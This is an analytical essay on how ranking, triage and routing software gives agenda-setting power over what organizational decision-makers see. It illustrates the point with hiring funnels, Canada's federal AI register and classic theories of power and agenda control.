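# Agenda-setting power of AI ranking, triage and routing systems inside organizations

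## How organizations sort what their decision-makers see

Large organizations receive more job applications, benefit claims, security alerts, complaints and internal reports than their staff can read. Many use software to score, rank, route and shorten this material before a recruiter, official or executive sees any of it. These people still make the decisions, but only about what the software shows them.

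Agenda-setting power is the ability to affect outcomes by controlling which items or options a decision-maker considers. Political scientists developed the concept for committees and legislatures, and in the 1960s Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz extended it to "nondecisions", matters that someone keeps from reaching the point of decision. A ranked list on a recruiter's screen looks like a small, routine case of this power, but whether it is one depends first on what the ranking software does to the items it handles.

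### Why organizations filter at all

Organizations had reason to filter information before they had this software. In 1971 Herbert Simon, an American scholar of organizations who later won the Nobel prize in economics, published an essay called "Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World". In the passage that Deeshaa's *Herbert Simon* (2015) reprints, Simon says that information uses up the attention of the people who receive it. Hence "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention", and somebody has to ration that attention.

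*Information and Attention*, a later essay on the same talk, quotes the design rule Simon drew from this: a new computer or department relieves the rest of an organization only if it takes in more information than it passes on. The question to ask is therefore how much information it keeps from reaching everyone else.

If the purpose of a filter is to withhold things, then hiding things is no objection to software that filters. A secretary who sorts the post hides things too. But software applies one rule to every item, at a volume no secretary could handle, and the person who wrote the rule may work in another department or company.

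### What the software does to an item

Suppose a bank's complaints office gets 2,000 emails a day and has the staff to answer 300.

A *score* is a number or label that software gives an item to guide what happens to it next. The bank's program might score each email from 0 to 100 on how likely it is to describe a fraud. The score affects what happens to the email only if there is a rule or habit of acting on it.

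A *ranking* orders items by score, and people usually read it from the top. It doesn't remove any emails, so a clerk with enough time could still scroll to number 1,950.

A *cutoff* is the score or position below which the organization rejects items, delays them or in practice does not read them. Sometimes an administrator sets the cutoff in the software, so that every email scoring under 20 gets a standard reply and its file is closed. If nobody sets one, the cutoff is the point where staff stop reading, such as email 300 if that is as far as they get before going home at five o'clock.

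*Triage*, a word from emergency medicine, means sorting cases by urgency, risk or promise to decide which get attention first, or at all. It combines the operations above. For example, an organization might handle reports of fraud first and leave questions about opening hours for later or unanswered.

*Routing* assigns an item to a particular person, team or automatic process. An email routed to the mortgage team or a chatbot keeps its full text, but the new reader may know less about the matter or have a lower limit on the refunds they can approve.

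A *summary* replaces the original items, so a manager who reads a one-page digest of the day's complaints has not read the complaints themselves. To find what the digest left out, the manager has to open the originals, whereas someone who distrusts a ranking can scroll further down it.

### One job application, step by step

Employers perform these operations in sequence when they hire. Many companies use an applicant-tracking system, which the careers office of the University of Nebraska–Lincoln describes as software that stores applications, does some of the screening, schedules interviews and sends notices. Products differ, but an application typically moves through the system as follows.

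Before anyone applies, a recruiter and the hiring manager write down the job criteria. They turn some into questions on the application form and others into things for the software to look for. When an application comes in, the software parses the résumé into fields such as employer, dates, degree and skills. Later steps use these fields, so if the software puts a job title in the wrong one, the error can count against an applicant whom a human reader would have passed.

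The next filter is a set of knockout questions about requirements the employer treats as indispensable, such as the right to work in the country or a driving licence. In Gem's system, an administrator writes them as rules for a single job post, and the software can reject a candidate who fails one and send the rejection email on a schedule. Kula's manual page *Knockout questions* describes a rival product that checks the rules in order, stops at the first one the candidate fully matches and logs its name. A recruiter can put the candidate back by hand. HigherMe, another maker, resets a failed candidate's score to zero but leaves the application visible on the dashboard. Staff can therefore reverse these rejections if they look at them.

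UC San Diego's careers guide *What Is an Applicant Tracking System* (2022) attributes such a rejection to the recruiter, not the software, because a human set the rule. The guide is right about who chose the rule but leaves out that nobody read the application.

Candidates who pass the knockout questions receive a match score, which measures how well their answers and parsed résumé fit the criteria. Sprockets scores answers against set criteria and may also compare the candidate with a profile of what suits the role. It tells customers that scores should support hiring decisions, not replace them. Kula has a separate setting that lets customers automatically reject candidates based on an AI score.

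The system can then sort the applications by score. A guide from the College of Wooster explains that if nobody has switched ranking on, applications appear in the order they arrived. A recruiter who reads only the first hundred is still selecting applicants by how quickly they applied.

People carry out the remaining steps. The recruiter reads applications and shortlists some, and the manager interviews the shortlisted applicants. Finally, an authorized person formally approves or refuses the hires. This step is the *final sign-off*. Every stage before it is an *upstream stage*, and the whole sequence, from the full pool to the few approvals, is a *selection funnel*.

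Hiring software may automatically reject fewer résumés for their wording than job-seekers often suppose. Mokaru, a software vendor, reports that another vendor, Enhancv, interviewed 25 American recruiters in 2025, and 23 said their systems did not automatically reject résumés for formatting, content or design. The other two used simple cutoffs, such as rejecting résumés with a match score below 75 percent. All 25 used knockout questions when a role had them. The sample is small, and the recruiters were describing their own practice to a company with something to sell, so the interviews cannot establish how common automatic rejection is. If they are roughly right, though, an applicant who passes the knockout questions and then hears nothing has usually not been rejected automatically. The application is still in the database, perhaps marked active, at a position in the list that no one reached.

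### A thousand applicants for ten jobs

In a simplified example, a thousand people apply for ten openings. The software scores all of them, and a recruiter sees the top 100. The company hires ten of those, and nobody reads the other 900 applications.

*Recruitment rewired*, a 2026 report by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data-protection regulator, draws on evidence from more than 30 employers that volunteered to take part. It gives the example of a company that gets around 10,000 applications a year for 100 apprentice and graduate roles and assesses the personality traits of everyone who meets the basic requirements. Employers in the sample tended to use automated tools early, before any direct human contact with the candidate. The uses the ICO saw included scoring and ranking CVs.

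The pressure to cut 1,000 applications to 100 comes from reading time. At two minutes per application, reading all 1,000 takes more than 33 hours, while reading 100 takes three hours and twenty minutes.

The recruiter is nominally choosing among 1,000 applicants but sees only 100 of them. The company turns down 990 people, and 900 of those rejections (91%) happen before anyone has read the application. The recruiter makes the other 90. A log of the recruiter's work would show someone who read every application on the screen and rejected nine out of ten. That is vigorous human judgment, but it covers only 100 people. The other 900 applications are the *unseen remainder*, the items that no authorized person looked at before the organization closed the matter.

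The company may still have hired well. If the score reliably puts the ten best candidates in the top 100, the recruiter saves thirty hours and loses nothing by ignoring the rest. If it does not, the recruiter cannot discover the mistake by reading those 100 files, because the strong candidates it missed are among the other 900.

A system may show a recruiter only the top 100 of 1,000 applicants, or it may show all 1,000 in order to a recruiter who has time to read only the first 100. The 101st application goes unread in both cases. The difference may matter a good deal when someone asks who was responsible, because in the second case the recruiter could have read further.

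### How common such systems are

On 28 November 2025, Canada published its first public register of AI in federal bodies, an unusually full list of government systems. The register covers more than 400 systems from 42 institutions (Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government*, 2025). It includes systems that departments are only exploring or developing, but leaves out AI inside low-risk commercial products such as spell checkers.

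Four researchers at the University of Toronto then went through the complete register and counted 409 systems, of which 39% were in production and 44% in development (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026, *Bureaucratic Silences*). About 86% were for government employees to use in their work rather than for the public.

They sorted the entries using ADMAPS, an existing framework for public-sector algorithms that covers the algorithm, the bureaucratic process around it and the discretion left to staff. The first author coded each entry's description. The other three discussed the codes, and the group merged, split or adjusted them until they had resolved their disagreements. They did not calculate intercoder reliability, the usual check on whether people who code the same text separately agree, and they cite guidelines in their field for leaving it out. Their categories are one group's careful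 reading of the register, and another group might categorize the entries differently.

They found that "a large subset" of the systems had the stated role of helping staff prioritize work, and that many others flagged anomalies or patterns. They give no count for either group, so the study supports calling these uses common but doesn't support a percentage. According to the register's individual entries, the border agency scores courier packages for risk. Its name-matching tool, Fuzzy Search/SSAName3, produces ranked matches and security flags and draws on 28 banks of personal data, more than any other system in the register. The employment department has one model that identifies unemployment-insurance cases where recalculation would change nothing, and another that highlights "essential details" for officers who review applications to hire temporary foreign workers. Other departments have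 tools that turn audio into transcripts and summaries.

Das and colleagues conclude from this that flagging systems determine "what deserves attention", and so which cases pass unnoticed, though officials still choose whether to escalate a case, open an investigation or dismiss a flag. Experienced officers with too many files have always started with the riskiest. Software turns that rule of thumb into a formal criterion and applies it earlier, in what the researchers call "upstream moments of attention-setting".

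This is a convincing account of where these tools sit in the process. It is less convincing on how much they change what officials do, because the researchers read descriptions of the systems and did not watch anyone use them. They acknowledge this, and note that the entry for SSAName3 barely covers how border officers handle its flags. Officers might have to act on every flag or might be free to ignore them all.

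The register is also incomplete. It lists 42 of the more than 200 federal departments and agencies. Chinook, a tool the immigration department has used in processing visas and permits, is not listed under that name. A second version of the register is due by the end of 2026, and the Government of Canada's *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment* recorded in June that a draft was on schedule.

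The best current figure for employers comes from *The State of AI in HR 2026*, which reports a December 2025 survey by SHRM, the American association of human-resources professionals, of its research panel. In the survey, 27% of organizations used AI in recruiting. (The report gives the sample as 1,908 people in one place and 1,722 in another, but the percentage would be fairly precise with either.) Recruiting here includes writing job advertisements and scheduling interviews as well as screening, so at most 27% of these organizations screen applicants with AI. SHRM's *AI HR 2026*, an article on the same survey, lists screening and matching résumés among the most common uses. The figure may miss plain knockout rules altogether, because they don't need AI.

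A survey that asked about screening directly got a higher number. Bramwell's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI* reports that 35% of 1,000 American hiring managers surveyed by Resume Genius, a résumé company, said their companies use AI to screen or rank applications. The SHRM survey's sponsor has less stake in the result, but the two results may conflict less than they seem to. Big employers have more hiring managers and are more likely to use AI. In SHRM's data, 60% of organizations with at least 5,000 employees used it somewhere in human resources, against 33% of those with fewer than 100. Big employers presumably also receive more applications, so the share of applicants whose applications go through such a system is probably larger than the share of employers that use one.

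## The second face of power and whether software can exercise it

In the 1950s, American social scientists disagreed about who ran the country's cities. The sociologist Floyd Hunter had studied Atlanta and concluded that a small group of leaders made the major decisions there. The political scientist Robert Dahl replied that Hunter had never tested this. Dahl proposed examining a fair sample of important decisions on which the supposed elite and other groups wanted different things, to see whether the elite regularly got its way, as Lukes (2005) recounts in *Power*.

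Dahl's *The Concept of Power* (1957) defines power as a relation between people in which A has power over B insofar as A gets B to do things that B would not otherwise do. A policeman who waves drivers off their usual route has power over them, but a man on a street corner who "commands" them to keep to the right does not, because they would keep to the right without him.

The amount of power is then a difference between two probabilities:

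M = P(B does x, given that A acts) − P(B does x, given that A does not act)

In Dahl's example, a professor threatens to fail a student who does not read a certain book over the holidays. The threat raises the chance that the student reads it from 1% to 99%, so M is 0.98.

Dahl then studied New Haven, Connecticut, for his book *Who Governs?* (1961). According to Baldwin's *The Faces of Power Revisited*, Dahl looked at urban redevelopment, public education and party nominations, and judged people influential if they successfully initiated proposals. The most influential people differed from one field to the next, so he found no single elite.

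### Grievances that never become issues

In 1962 Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected that this method could find power only in disputes that somebody had raised. It would miss a group that kept a proposal from ever coming up. They called keeping proposals from coming up the second face of power, the first being victory in open decisions. Stone (2006) describes their position as neither elitist nor pluralist, so they were not defending Hunter.

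In *Decisions and Nondecisions*, Bachrach and Baratz (1963) wrote that nondecision-making occurs when a community's dominant values, accepted procedures, power relations or instruments of force keep a grievance from growing into an issue that calls for a decision. This differs from deciding not to act, because nobody has to refuse anything. Their example comes from a study of a small town given the pseudonym Springdale. School administrators there kept their complaints to themselves because they knew that rural values prevailed, that the town settled everything by unanimous vote and that nonprofessionals held the leading posts.

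Bachrach and Baratz called this background pressure the "mobilization of bias", a term they took from the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider. He held that every political organization favours some conflicts and suppresses others: "Some issues are organized into politics while others are organized out."

Under criticism, Bachrach and Baratz later conceded that researchers must find some conflict, open or hidden, before they can identify power, and must otherwise assume that people really agree. Lukes questioned that assumption, since power might prevent conflict by securing people's consent. This is his third dimension of power, which acts on what people want or think possible.

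The complaints office that gets 2,000 emails a day can illustrate all three. Suppose the bank charges a fee on dormant accounts.

- In the first case, the head of complaints asks the bank's policy committee to abolish the fee. The finance director objects, and the committee keeps it. Anyone can read in the minutes who won.
- In the second, the committee never discusses the fee. The software scores emails on how likely they are to describe a fraud, so emails about the fee score near zero. Their senders get a standard reply, and the committee's papers contain nothing about them.
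- In the third, hardly anyone writes in, because customers have come to believe that all banks charge such fees and that complaining is pointless.

Software that scores each email separately can also hide how many emails raise the same problem. A single complaint about a small fee is trivial and may deserve a low score, but three hundred a week are a policy question. Nobody will see that there are so many unless the bank also counts complaints by subject.

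### A manager, a board and a computer

People filtered what their superiors saw long before they had ranking software. Pettigrew's *Information Control as a Power Resource* (1972) examined a company's decision to buy a computer. One manager was a "gatekeeper", someone placed where information has to pass, and filtered what the board learned to tilt the purchase towards a preferred option. Pettigrew traced the filtering within the company and between it and outside organizations, using both unobtrusive methods and ones that the people studied could notice and react to. He argued that gatekeepers have more room to influence a novel decision because of the uncertainty around it.

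*The Industrial Purchasing Decision as a Political Process* (Pettigrew, 1975) covers four computer purchases by a large English organization between 1957 and 1968, including a contract that eventually reached £3.5 million. The competing suppliers had unequal access to influential people in the firm and unequal knowledge of how it worked.

The board kept its right to decide throughout. Dahl had imagined a similar case, in which a company's top officials immediately obey every new policy from the president, but the head of sales proposed each policy first. So Dahl had already recognized, before his critics wrote, that power can lie with someone who influences a decision before another person signs it. Baldwin argues that Dahl's general definition always covered agenda control, and that Bachrach and Baratz were attacking one of the six measures of influence in *Who Governs?* rather than the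 definition. He seems to be right about the definition, because it requires only that A change what B does, and A can do that by keeping information from B.

Pettigrew's manager is only a partial precedent for a ranker. Both influence what a decision-maker sees, but the manager wanted a particular result and knew what the board was missing. A scoring program has no preference among suppliers, though the people who bought or built it may. Pettigrew's case study also covers only one firm, so it shows that gatekeeping can steer a large decision but not how often it does.

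### The argument in four premises

The case for treating control over a ranking as power can be put like this:

1. People can decide only on what reaches them.
2. The ranker settles what reaches them.
3. Settling this changes outcomes.
4. An ability to change outcomes in this way is power.

"People can decide only on what reaches them" is too strong, because people can also decide cases they never see by setting a general rule. An administrator who tells the software to reject everyone without a driving licence has decided about applicants whose files nobody will open. But people can't weigh a particular case on its merits when they know nothing about it. This narrower premise still holds, and it has most force in organizations where the queue is the only way to learn about a case. Elsewhere, a colleague may recommend an applicant, or an angry customer may write to the chief executive at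 home.

Ranking software comes close to determining what reaches people if it closes every file below a cutoff. If it only orders a list, the reader's time matters as much as the order. Outsiders often cannot tell which of these a system does, as with the Canadian border agency's name-matching tool.

Dahl's formula helps with the claim about outcomes because using it requires saying what would have happened otherwise. In the earlier example, the recruiter reads 100 of the thousand applications. Suppose one applicant is strong enough that she would have a 30% chance of being hired if the recruiter read her application. If the recruiter picked 100 applications at random, hers would have a 10% chance of being read, so she would have a 3% chance of getting the job. A ranker that puts her at position 50 raises this to 30%, which gives an M of 0.27. One that puts her at position 400 lowers it to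 zero, which gives an M of −0.03.

The ranker's power depends on what it replaced. Suppose the recruiter would otherwise have read all 1,000 applications and, to keep the arithmetic simple, the applicant would still have had a 0.3 probability of being hired. Ranking her 50th then makes no difference to her chances, while ranking her 400th lowers them by the full 30 percentage points.

In the extreme case, a ranker always puts at the top exactly the people the recruiter would have picked after reading every application. It then has no effect on who gets hired compared with a full reading, but its effect may be very large compared with reading in order of arrival. A claim that a ranking "shaped the decision" therefore means little without a stated alternative. Many rankings surely do shape decisions, but the size of the effect must be measured or derived case by case. Theorems about control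 of the options are relevant to how large it could be.

### Whether power needs intention

Of these premises, philosophers and political scientists would contest the last, that an ability to change outcomes in this way is power. Suppose a recruiter's list is alphabetical and the recruiter stops reading at G. The company hires Adams and never considers Young. The order changed the outcome, but it would be odd to say that the alphabet or Adams has power.

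In *Power and Luck*, Lukes and Haglund address the question behind this example, which is whether people who get what they want without trying have power or only luck. Adams is lucky, and so is an applicant whose phrasing happens to suit a match score. The administrator is in a different position, having chosen alphabetical order and being able to change it tomorrow.

Whether software can exercise power depends on whose account one follows. Dahl restricts power to relations among people, including groups, offices and governments, so on his definition software cannot hold power but a personnel department can. It is less clear whether the department must also have intended the effect. Lukes has complained that Dahl's 1957 definition is so broad that it includes accidental influence. Baldwin answers that to "get" someone to do something already implies a purpose. Dahl's own text gives some support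 to both. He writes of a "successful attempt" by A, the party exercising power, but he also states that M, his measure of power, does not depend on A's intent.

Bachrach and Baratz are hard to cite in support of the claim that rankers exercise power. In their 1963 article, they argue that power in the strict sense exists only if A and B disagree and B complies for fear of a sanction. A soldier who halts at a sentry's order because he believes in obeying sentries has not submitted to power, even if the sentry is pointing a gun at him. By that standard, a recruiter who reads the top 100 applications isn't submitting to power, because the software carries no threat of a sanction.

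Their category of manipulation fits better. It covers people who comply without recognizing where a demand comes from or what it is. The fit is not exact, because they describe a manipulator as trying to disguise the demand, and a recruiter usually knows that the list is ranked. (The article's text also requires a conflict of values for manipulation, but its summary table does not.) Their 1970 book is easier to apply. In a passage that Lukes quotes, it attributes power to anyone who "consciously or unconsciously" creates or reinforces barriers to the public airing of policy conflicts.

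Agenda-setting power includes Bachrach and Baratz's second face of power, but unlike their strict sense of "power", it does not require a threat. It is therefore broader than their strict sense and closer to Dahl's.

Definitions of power also differ on whether it must affect anyone's interests. Lukes's 1974 definition required that A's power harm B's interests. According to Baldwin, Lukes dropped this condition in 2005, citing teaching, parenting and seat belts, but still required that power benefit A. Dahl preferred to define power and interests separately, since one can still describe how they are connected. His approach is more useful for rankings. A filter that reliably finds the best applicants has a large effect on the shortlist and serves the recruiter well. If power required harm, such a filter would involve no power, and one would have to decide whether it was beneficial before asking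 how much it controlled.

*Nondecisions and Power* (Debnam, 1975) treats a community's inaction as a matter of power if a researcher can show that it was intentional. Applied strictly, this test excludes effects that people cause through carelessness. The bank administrator who set up a fraud score without thinking about fees would have no power over what the committee discusses, even though changing one setting could put the fee on its agenda next month. Control seems a better test than intention. Someone who can change what the decision-maker sees has agenda-setting power, and whether they foresaw the effect matters mainly for how much to blame them. If nobody can change an effect, it is a bias in the system rather than a power that someone holds, though it may still be unjust.

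On this view, the software is the means of exercising power. Lazar (2024) uses similar language in *Automatic Authorities*, describing people as increasingly subject to power exercised "by means of" automated systems. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) disagree, at least about certain advanced systems, which they think have become "de facto centers of power". They propose treating these systems as a fourth kind of actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises.

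Their proposal is of little use for the systems described so far. A knockout rule or a match score does what somebody configured it to do, and calling it an actor would only distract from that person. The case is harder when a system works out for itself what an executive should see, because its operators may be unable to say what rule it follows. Even then, somebody chose to put it between the executive and the material and can remove it. Whether that is the vendor, the administrator or the manager is a separate question.

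### Can anyone study a nondecision?

Wolfinger (1971), in *Nondecisions and the Study of Local Politics*, pointed out that nobody, including Bachrach and Baratz, had done empirical research explicitly on nondecisions. He blamed the concept, which he said rested on unrealistic assumptions about political life and required data that were difficult or impossible to get. He argued that even the data researchers could get gave no sensible basis for conclusions about who held power.

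Bachrach and Baratz had foreseen part of this. They granted that a nondecision is invisible, but held that researchers can observe the grievance and the bias that works against it. The political scientist Matthew Crenson took a similar approach in 1971, comparing 51 cities to find out what influenced whether air pollution became an issue. Debnam admired his ingenuity but complained that the cities had been reduced to "little more than statistical artifacts".

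Software records can be a good answer to the complaint that the data are unobtainable. Springdale's school administrators left no record of the complaints they did not make. A hiring system, by contrast, may keep every application it received, with its score and position in the list, and one product already mentioned logs which knockout rule a candidate met. If the employer keeps these records and lets a researcher see them, the researcher can count the excluded applications and read some of them.

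Logs are a weaker answer to Wolfinger's other complaints. A log can show that the software left an application at position 400, but somebody has to read the application to judge whether a recruiter would have wanted it and whether leaving it there was wrong. The log also does not show whose interests the ordering served. It contains only what people submitted, so the customers in the third version of the bank example, who never wrote in, are still missing.

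Wolfinger also objected that, under the definition in Bachrach and Baratz's 1970 book, a decision-maker seems to commit a nondecision "every time he wins". A similar problem arises with rankings. If every unread item is a nondecision, a recruiter who reads 100 of 1,000 applications in a morning produces 900 nondecisions, and the term means no more than "unread". It is more useful when limited to claims or grievances that would have required a decision if they had got through. That includes the complaints about the bank's fee but excludes most job applications, although control over which applications a recruiter sees is still agenda-setting power.

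Debnam's main criticism was that Bachrach and Baratz conflated covert control, where somebody suppresses an issue on purpose, with a general mobilization of bias. He also thought that ordinary analysis of decisions could do everything their concept required. Suppose the bank's committee never hears about the fee. Perhaps an administrator lowered the scores of fee complaints to spare the finance director embarrassment, or perhaps the fraud score pushed them down the list as a side effect. The email log might look the same either way. To tell the two apart, an investigator would look at who changed the settings, when and why, which is ordinary analysis of a decision. Debnam's point is stronger for ranking software than it was for city politics, because most of the software's exclusions result from a setting that somebody chose or left alone.

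### "Anticipatory influence"

The most direct recent attempt to apply this tradition to organizational software is *AI Power at Tempo* (2026), a working paper by Zachary Tumin and Rasmus Edelmann at Columbia University. They use the term "anticipatory influence" for the way AI systems structure action before anyone chooses, through ranking, routing, defaults, thresholds and queues. They observe that organizations often design and install these without formal policy review.

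The paper's most useful idea is the "harness", meaning everything around a model that turns its output into action: data pipelines, workflows, decision rights, human oversight and feedback loops. Two banks could use the same fraud score but affect customers very differently if one closes low-scoring files and the other only prints the score beside each email. Earlier, in *The Age of Pre-emptive Power*, Tumin and Edelmann (2025) turned this idea into questions one could put to an actual organization, asking who framed the objective the system optimizes, who chose the data, who set the thresholds and who designed the means of overriding it.

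They are less convincing when they announce a new kind of power. In the 2025 paper, anticipatory influence is not yet a new face of power; it becomes one, "pre-emptive power", when a system can act on its forecasts, alone or in close coordination with people. By that test an automatic rejection would count and a list that the recruiter is free to ignore probably would not. In the May 2026 version, Tumin and Edelmann, in *AI Power at Tempo*, present pre-emptive power as a fourth face beside those of Dahl, Bachrach and Baratz, and Lukes. But deciding what goes into a queue before the decision-maker arrives is what Bachrach and Baratz were writing about in 1962. Prediction and automatic action make this faster and extend it to far more cases, which is important, though it hardly requires another face. (The fourth place is not even vacant: Baldwin notes that some scholars have already given it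 to Michel Foucault.)

The two versions also differ on how far power has moved. The April version states that power no longer resides primarily in decisions made at the moment of choice and that it resides in the upstream systems. The May version states that it resides in those systems "as well". The May wording is easier to defend, because a recruiter still has plenty of power over the applicants on the shortlist.

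Their evidence is mostly cases. In the April version, the failures include Klarna's automated customer service, an Optum health algorithm that encoded racial bias, and the 2023 train derailment at East Palestine, Ohio. The successes include a system that sends stroke alerts at UC Davis Health. The authors attribute the failures to weak harnesses and the successes to well-designed ones. This explanation will fit almost any case unless someone can grade a harness before knowing the outcome.

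*AI Power at Tempo* also describes the failures it covers as systems that sensed or predicted accurately but could not turn the signal into appropriate action. A warning that nobody acts on is a poor example of upstream power because it does not change the outcome. The paper cites its strongest evidence, a randomized trial with 515 firms, to show that the value firms get from AI is limited by managers' capacity to discover where in production it can help. That may well be true, but the trial does not test whether a ranking changes what a decision-maker chooses.

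Patternizr, a New York Police Department program, searches police data for similar crimes and connects them, so it can affect which cases an investigator considers together. Police Magazine's *NYPD Develops AI Analytics Tool for Fighting Crime* (2019) reports that the department had used it since December 2016 and first disclosed its existence in April 2019. For more than two years, people outside the department could not question what it brought to investigators' attention. To show that it had agenda-setting power over investigations, one would also need to know which connections investigators pursued that they would have missed without it.

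## How much control of the options can achieve

Economists and political scientists have worked out how far someone who controls the options can move a decision away from what the decision-maker wants. The answer depends largely on what happens if the decision-maker rejects every option, and on what each side knows. Some of these results apply to ranked lists much better than others.

### Take it or leave it

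In many American school districts, officials propose a budget and residents vote yes or no. If residents vote no, the district gets a fallback budget, usually set by law. In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, Romer and Rosenthal (1978) asked how big a budget the officials could get. They assumed a single vote, no rival proposals, and officials who know what every voter wants and seek the largest budget that will pass.

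Suppose one voter decides the result. Her ideal budget is M, and she dislikes a budget above M as much as one equally far below it. If the fallback Q is below M, she accepts any budget at least as close to M as Q is. The highest of these is 2M − Q.

With M = 50 and Q = 20, the fallback is 30 below her ideal, so she accepts anything up to 30 above it. Officials who want 100 propose 80 and get it, which leaves her no better off than if she had voted no. (Romer and Rosenthal allow for voters with other kinds of preferences. The formula follows from the geometry that Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989), in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*, use for voters who care only about distance from their ideal.)

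| Fallback (Q) | Highest budget a voter with M = 50 accepts |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 20 | 80 |
| 40 | 60 |
| 50 | 50 |

The officials' power grows as the fallback gets worse for the voter and disappears once the fallback reaches the voter's ideal. Romer and Rosenthal concluded that "zero-base" budgeting, which requires agencies to justify their whole budget from nothing, could increase spending, though reformers wanted it to control spending. If the alternative to an agency's proposal is no money at all, legislators who want the agency to survive will accept a larger budget than they would if the fallback were last year's budget.

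In 1978 this was a prediction, and Romer and Rosenthal proposed testing it in Oregon, where each district's fallback depended on a base related to its spending in 1916. If it was right, districts with a low base would, other things equal, be spending more sixty years later than those with a high base.

A hiring manager's fallback is whatever happens if she rejects the whole list. If that would leave a post empty for three months on a ward short of nurses, she will accept candidates she would refuse if she could wait.

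A ranker usually supplies information as well as options, because it shows a score beside each name. *Persuasion in Veto Bargaining* (2023) extends Romer and Rosenthal's model to a proposer who can also choose what the other side learns before voting, which can further increase the proposer's power.

### The order of votes

Romer and Rosenthal's voters face one proposal. With a series of votes, the person who chooses the order can sometimes do much more. Richard McKelvey proved the best-known result of this kind in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* (1976). When options differ in at least two respects, there is almost always a chain of majority votes that leads from any option to any other. Someone who knows everyone's preferences and chooses the proposals can therefore get almost any outcome, if the members vote at each step for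 whichever of the two options they prefer. McKelvey's *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (1979) extended the result to much more general preferences and noted that the chain can even end at an option that everyone likes less than some alternative.

The preferences in the example below come from *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022), with a hiring panel and four applicants in place of the paper's voters and policies.

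| Panel member | First choice | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Zhou | Walsh | Xu | Yates |
| Ben | Xu | Yates | Zhou | Walsh |
| Carla | Yates | Zhou | Walsh | Xu |

Anna, Ben and Carla are on a hiring panel, and Zhou is the front-runner. The chair, who has no vote, wants Walsh. She first proposes replacing Zhou with Yates, and Ben and Carla vote yes. She then proposes replacing Yates with Xu, and Anna and Ben vote yes. Finally she proposes replacing Xu with Walsh, and Anna and Carla vote yes. The panel hires Walsh, although all three members prefer Zhou.

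Panel members who look ahead can do better, at least if the chair has to announce the order in advance. The best she can then get is Xu. But Ali and colleagues show that if she can choose each proposal after seeing the previous vote, she can get Walsh in three rounds, even from members who foresee every step. A deadline matters here, because earlier work they cite found that an agenda setter's power shrinks severely when members can keep reconsidering without limit.

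Feld and colleagues describe practical limits on the chair's control. The chair must know everyone's preferences, and members must be willing to switch for tiny improvements. If opinions are spread fairly evenly around a centre, moving the group far from it can take too many votes to be practical. Under ordinary parliamentary rules, the existing position also enters the voting last, so the chair can only get something that a majority prefers to it. The existing position therefore limits the chair in the same way as the fallback in Romer and Rosenthal's problem.

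Charles Plott and Michael Levine tried agenda control on a real group, a large flying club they belonged to, and described it in *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978). The club had to decide how many aircraft to have and of which types. Preliminary meetings had cut hundreds of thousands of possible fleets to a few hundred, and the club was to choose one by majority vote at a single meeting. The two had their own preferences about the fleet and an opportunity to shape the agenda. The order of votes influenced the club's choice, and Plott and Levine later tested agenda influence in laboratory committees.

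An invented example shows how the order of questions can change the result. A club of 100 members is choosing a fleet of aircraft. Forty want six basic aircraft, 35 want seven basic aircraft, and 25 want seven including a luxury model. If they can't have the luxury model, those 25 would rather save money and have six. The other 75 prefer basic aircraft. Suppose the chair first asks "six or seven?" and members vote for the number in their favourite fleet. Seven wins by 60 to 40, and the club then votes for seven basic aircraft. If the chair instead asks first whether to include a luxury model, the club votes no by 75 to 25, and six then beats seven by 65 to 35.

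Plott and Levine wrote only that control "appears to be possible" within a range of circumstances whose boundaries nobody yet knew. The laboratory work was needed because one club meeting cannot establish how often such agendas work.

These results apply more to hiring panels and other committees than to a recruiter working alone. If one person has consistent preferences and compares everyone on the list, the order of the comparisons doesn't affect the choice. Whoever controls a lone recruiter's list gets most of their power by leaving people off it or by putting them below the point where the recruiter stops reading.

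### Formal and real authority

A recruiter's power to overrule the software at any time may only weakly limit the software's influence. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) explains why by distinguishing formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. A boss who knows little about the projects on her desk keeps formal authority but loses real authority, because overruling a better-informed subordinate could mean picking a worse project.

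In their model, the boss learns enough to choose for herself with probability E, and then takes her favourite project, worth B to her. If she learns nothing, the subordinate is informed with probability e and recommends *his* favourite. On average this is worth a fraction α of B to her, where α measures how closely their interests agree. Before subtracting the cost of her own effort, she can expect

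E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B

Suppose B is 100, e is 0.8 and α is 0.6. A boss who has time to investigate properly, with E at 0.9, can expect 94.8, and the subordinate's recommendation settles the matter only 8% of the time. If she is overloaded and E falls to 0.2, she keeps the same formal powers but can expect 58.4, and his recommendation settles the matter 64% of the time.

Urgency has a similar effect, since a boss with little time investigates less. She approves her subordinate's recommendation because it is better on average than doing nothing or choosing blindly. If their interests were so opposed that the options he preferred usually harmed her, approving them unread would make no sense.

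Recruiters interviewed for *Resume-ing Control* (2026) describe something close to this. One asked, "I'm the deciding factor, right?" Another used an AI agent to screen résumés and could "almost blindly" move forward the 15% of candidates it approved. These recruiters have formal authority but little real authority, though the interviews don't establish whether they would have chosen different people.

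Part of Aghion and Tirole's argument does not carry over to software. They found an advantage in overload: a subordinate who expects less interference works harder to find good projects. A ranking program processes the same files whether or not anyone checks its results, so a manager who stops checking it loses control without getting more effort in return. (The people who maintain the program might respond to being left alone, for better or worse.)

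Aghion and Tirole also warn against measuring real authority by counting how often bosses overrule their subordinates. A subordinate who knows a project will fail does not propose it. Likewise, a recruiter may accept nearly everyone on a list because she has stopped checking, or because the software has learned her tastes and lists the people she would have picked.

### The range of a ranker's control

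In a simple ranking case, a manager sees a list of applicants, rates each of them accurately out of 100 and hires the best. She reopens the search instead if the best person on the list rates below 60. The best applicant in the whole pool would rate 95.

Someone who controls the list and knows how the manager would rate everyone can then get her to hire any applicant who rates between 60 and 95. To get an applicant who rates 72 hired, this person leaves out everyone who rates higher. The manager correctly picks the best person on her list, unaware that someone who rates 95 applied. But if the best person on the list rates only 58, she starts again instead of hiring them.

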